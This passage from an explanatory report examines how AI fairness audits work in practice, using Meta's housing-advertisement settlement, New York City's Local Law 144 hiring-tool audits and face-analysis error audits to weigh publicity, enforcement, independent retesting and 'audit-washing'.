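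The targets allow this. They are based on views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give a small advertisement the same weight as a huge one. Using data on political advertisements as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19% of advertisements, as the 81% target would allow, nearly 79% of all views would not be subject to the limit. They don't suggest that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's calculation would not reveal it if it did.

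Meta has also extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement doesn't bind it. The researchers ran the hair product advertisement three times under each label. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The test was small, with one product and a few runs, but the system had much less effect under the job and credit labels, where nobody could enforce a target.

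Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024 and revised the last one that December. When the Justice Department agreed the targets, it said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to show every four months that it meets the targets, although the law against housing discrimination still applies.

### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools but doesn't require employers to act on the results. Publishing the results was supposed to be enough, because applicants would see the figures, employers would worry about their reputations, and vendors would build fairer tools.

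For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts, including auditors, between July and December 2023, the law's first six months. Most of them liked the law's aims but didn't think it was effective. The researchers could find only 19 published audits, five of them from vendors that the law doesn't cover. Later searches found more, including the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, but Wright and colleagues found reports from only 18 of 391 employers.

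Several interviewees blamed the law's narrow definition of a hiring tool, the result of industry lobbying, because it lets many employers decide that their own tools are exempt. Clients who did call an auditor often first asked whether an audit was worth the money.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the records, and some refused to release them or cited confidentiality agreements. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Others thought that because they had never recorded applicants' ethnicity, their tools couldn't be biased. One auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. As long as others could, a rise in the published ratios from one year to the next would not prove that the tools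 had become fairer.

The state comptroller's office then reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In its December 2025 report, the office called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, but when the state auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying, since other callers may not have reached it either.

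The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help deciding whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department did little to inform employers and applicants about the law.

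The state's review was itself an audit, and it seems to have had some effect. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over a few weeks later. By November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. But Levine arrived with a reputation for aggressive enforcement and a new mayor's support, so the department might have become tougher without the review. This makes the review's effect hard to isolate, as with the chatbot whose developer released a better model.

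Enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has so far produced results mostly in areas other than AI audits. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment against an employment agency for charging job seekers illegal fees, with more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution. Food delivery platforms agreed to pay more than $5 million over workers' pay. There seems to be no public record yet of a penalty under Local Law 144. The department can clearly win large cases when it chooses to bring them, so a weak agency alone doesn't explain the law's weak record.

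No study has shown whether applicants have been treated more fairly since the audit law took effect. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees. The study would be more informative if it followed the same employers over several years and compared their hiring in the city with their hiring elsewhere, where the audit law does not apply.

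### What seems to make the difference

Birhane, Steed and colleagues considered the wider field in a 2024 review, *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*. They compared audits by regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They connect an audit's success to its design and its institutional setting as well as its methods. The three cases above fit that conclusion:

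| | Face analysis | Meta's housing advertisements | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the results | Independent researchers | The reviewer and the Justice Department | The employer |
| Who can demand a change | Nobody, but customers can compare products | A federal court | Nobody under this law |
| Who tests again | The researchers, after 15 months | The reviewer, using Meta's data | An auditor whom the employer chooses |
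| Measured change | Far fewer errors on darker-skinned women | More even audiences, but fewer people reached | None so far |

Publicity worked in the face analysis case partly because the researchers named several competitors at once. A company that did nothing would have looked worse than a rival that released an update, and software developers choosing a product could act on the difference. Job applicants are in a much weaker position, since few will turn down a job because of an impact ratio, even if they find the report. Fixing the errors also helped the companies, because reducing errors on darker-skinned women made their products more accurate overall. Publicity alone may do less when a fair system costs more to run.

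In that situation, a forum with the power to impose a remedy matters more. Meta's fine was tiny for a company of its size, but it also had to meet targets under a court's supervision. Its system did much less for job and credit advertisements, which no court was checking. New York State's comptroller had less power and couldn't make city agencies follow the office's 2023 advice on AI. Publishing both reports kept up the pressure, but Route Fifty reports that the city had only partly followed the advice three years later.

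In all of these cases, someone other than the organisation under review repeated the test. Without the repeat tests, IBM's 3.46% would have been the only figure available, nobody would have known that Meta's first settlement had left the bias in place, and the city could have reported one problem in 32 audits. The choice of measure also matters, because organisations tend to improve whatever the auditor counts. Meta had to equalise views, and it did so while reaching fewer people.

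Three well-documented cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Researchers are also more likely to write about audits that had a visible effect, or that failed publicly, than about the many whose results stayed inside the company. Some of those may have led to unpublicised improvements.

### Audit-washing

Some critics think a weak audit is worse than none. They call it "audit-washing" when an organisation uses a weak or narrow audit to suggest that its system is sounder than the evidence shows. An organisation can do this without lying. When Meta announced that an independent reviewer had verified its system, many readers would have assumed that the reviewer had tested some advertisements. In New York, an employer can truthfully announce that its hiring tool has had an independent bias audit, even if that audit used invented data or found a large disparity. Groves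 and colleagues heard that some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department of the same company counted as independent.

The usual reply is that an industry has to start somewhere, and one interviewee argued that later audits could not improve without the first ones. Several auditors described lasting benefits for their clients. One said that preparing for the audit gave companies a single document describing their AI system, and another that staff outside the technical team realised they could have a say in how the company used AI. A third had clients who were reluctant to hand over data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access.

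These are plausible effects, but the people reporting them sell audits. Many also sell advice on responsible AI, which two of them said was more lucrative than the audits. Nobody asked the clients' staff whether they had noticed a difference. An audit can also leave a company with good documentation of a tool that still rejects qualified women.

A better argument for weak audits is that, if they are public, other people can examine them. The state auditors found 17 potential problems in the same published audits in which the city had found one. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing data mattered only because the reports had to state how many applicants were left out. A regulator, journalist or rejected applicant can use even a poor audit to start an inquiry if it reveals its data and methods, but they cannot check one that gives only a reassuring verdict, such as a green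 label reading "clear".

The threat of stricter enforcement could lead employers to fix problems or to keep them private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such advice confidential, and fix any gaps before the city finds them. An employer that follows this advice may well repair a biased tool, which would benefit applicants. But if the review revealed a serious problem and the employer chose not to fix it, applicants would probably never find out.

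Weak audits might also do harm by taking the place of stronger rules, though there is little evidence on this yet. Connecticut based part of a new law on New York's but left out the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants which tool they use and what personal data it analyses. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. A careful test could therefore help an employer in court, an incentive that New York's law lacks. A superficial test might help too, unless the judge or the applicant's lawyers know enough to question the employer's methods.
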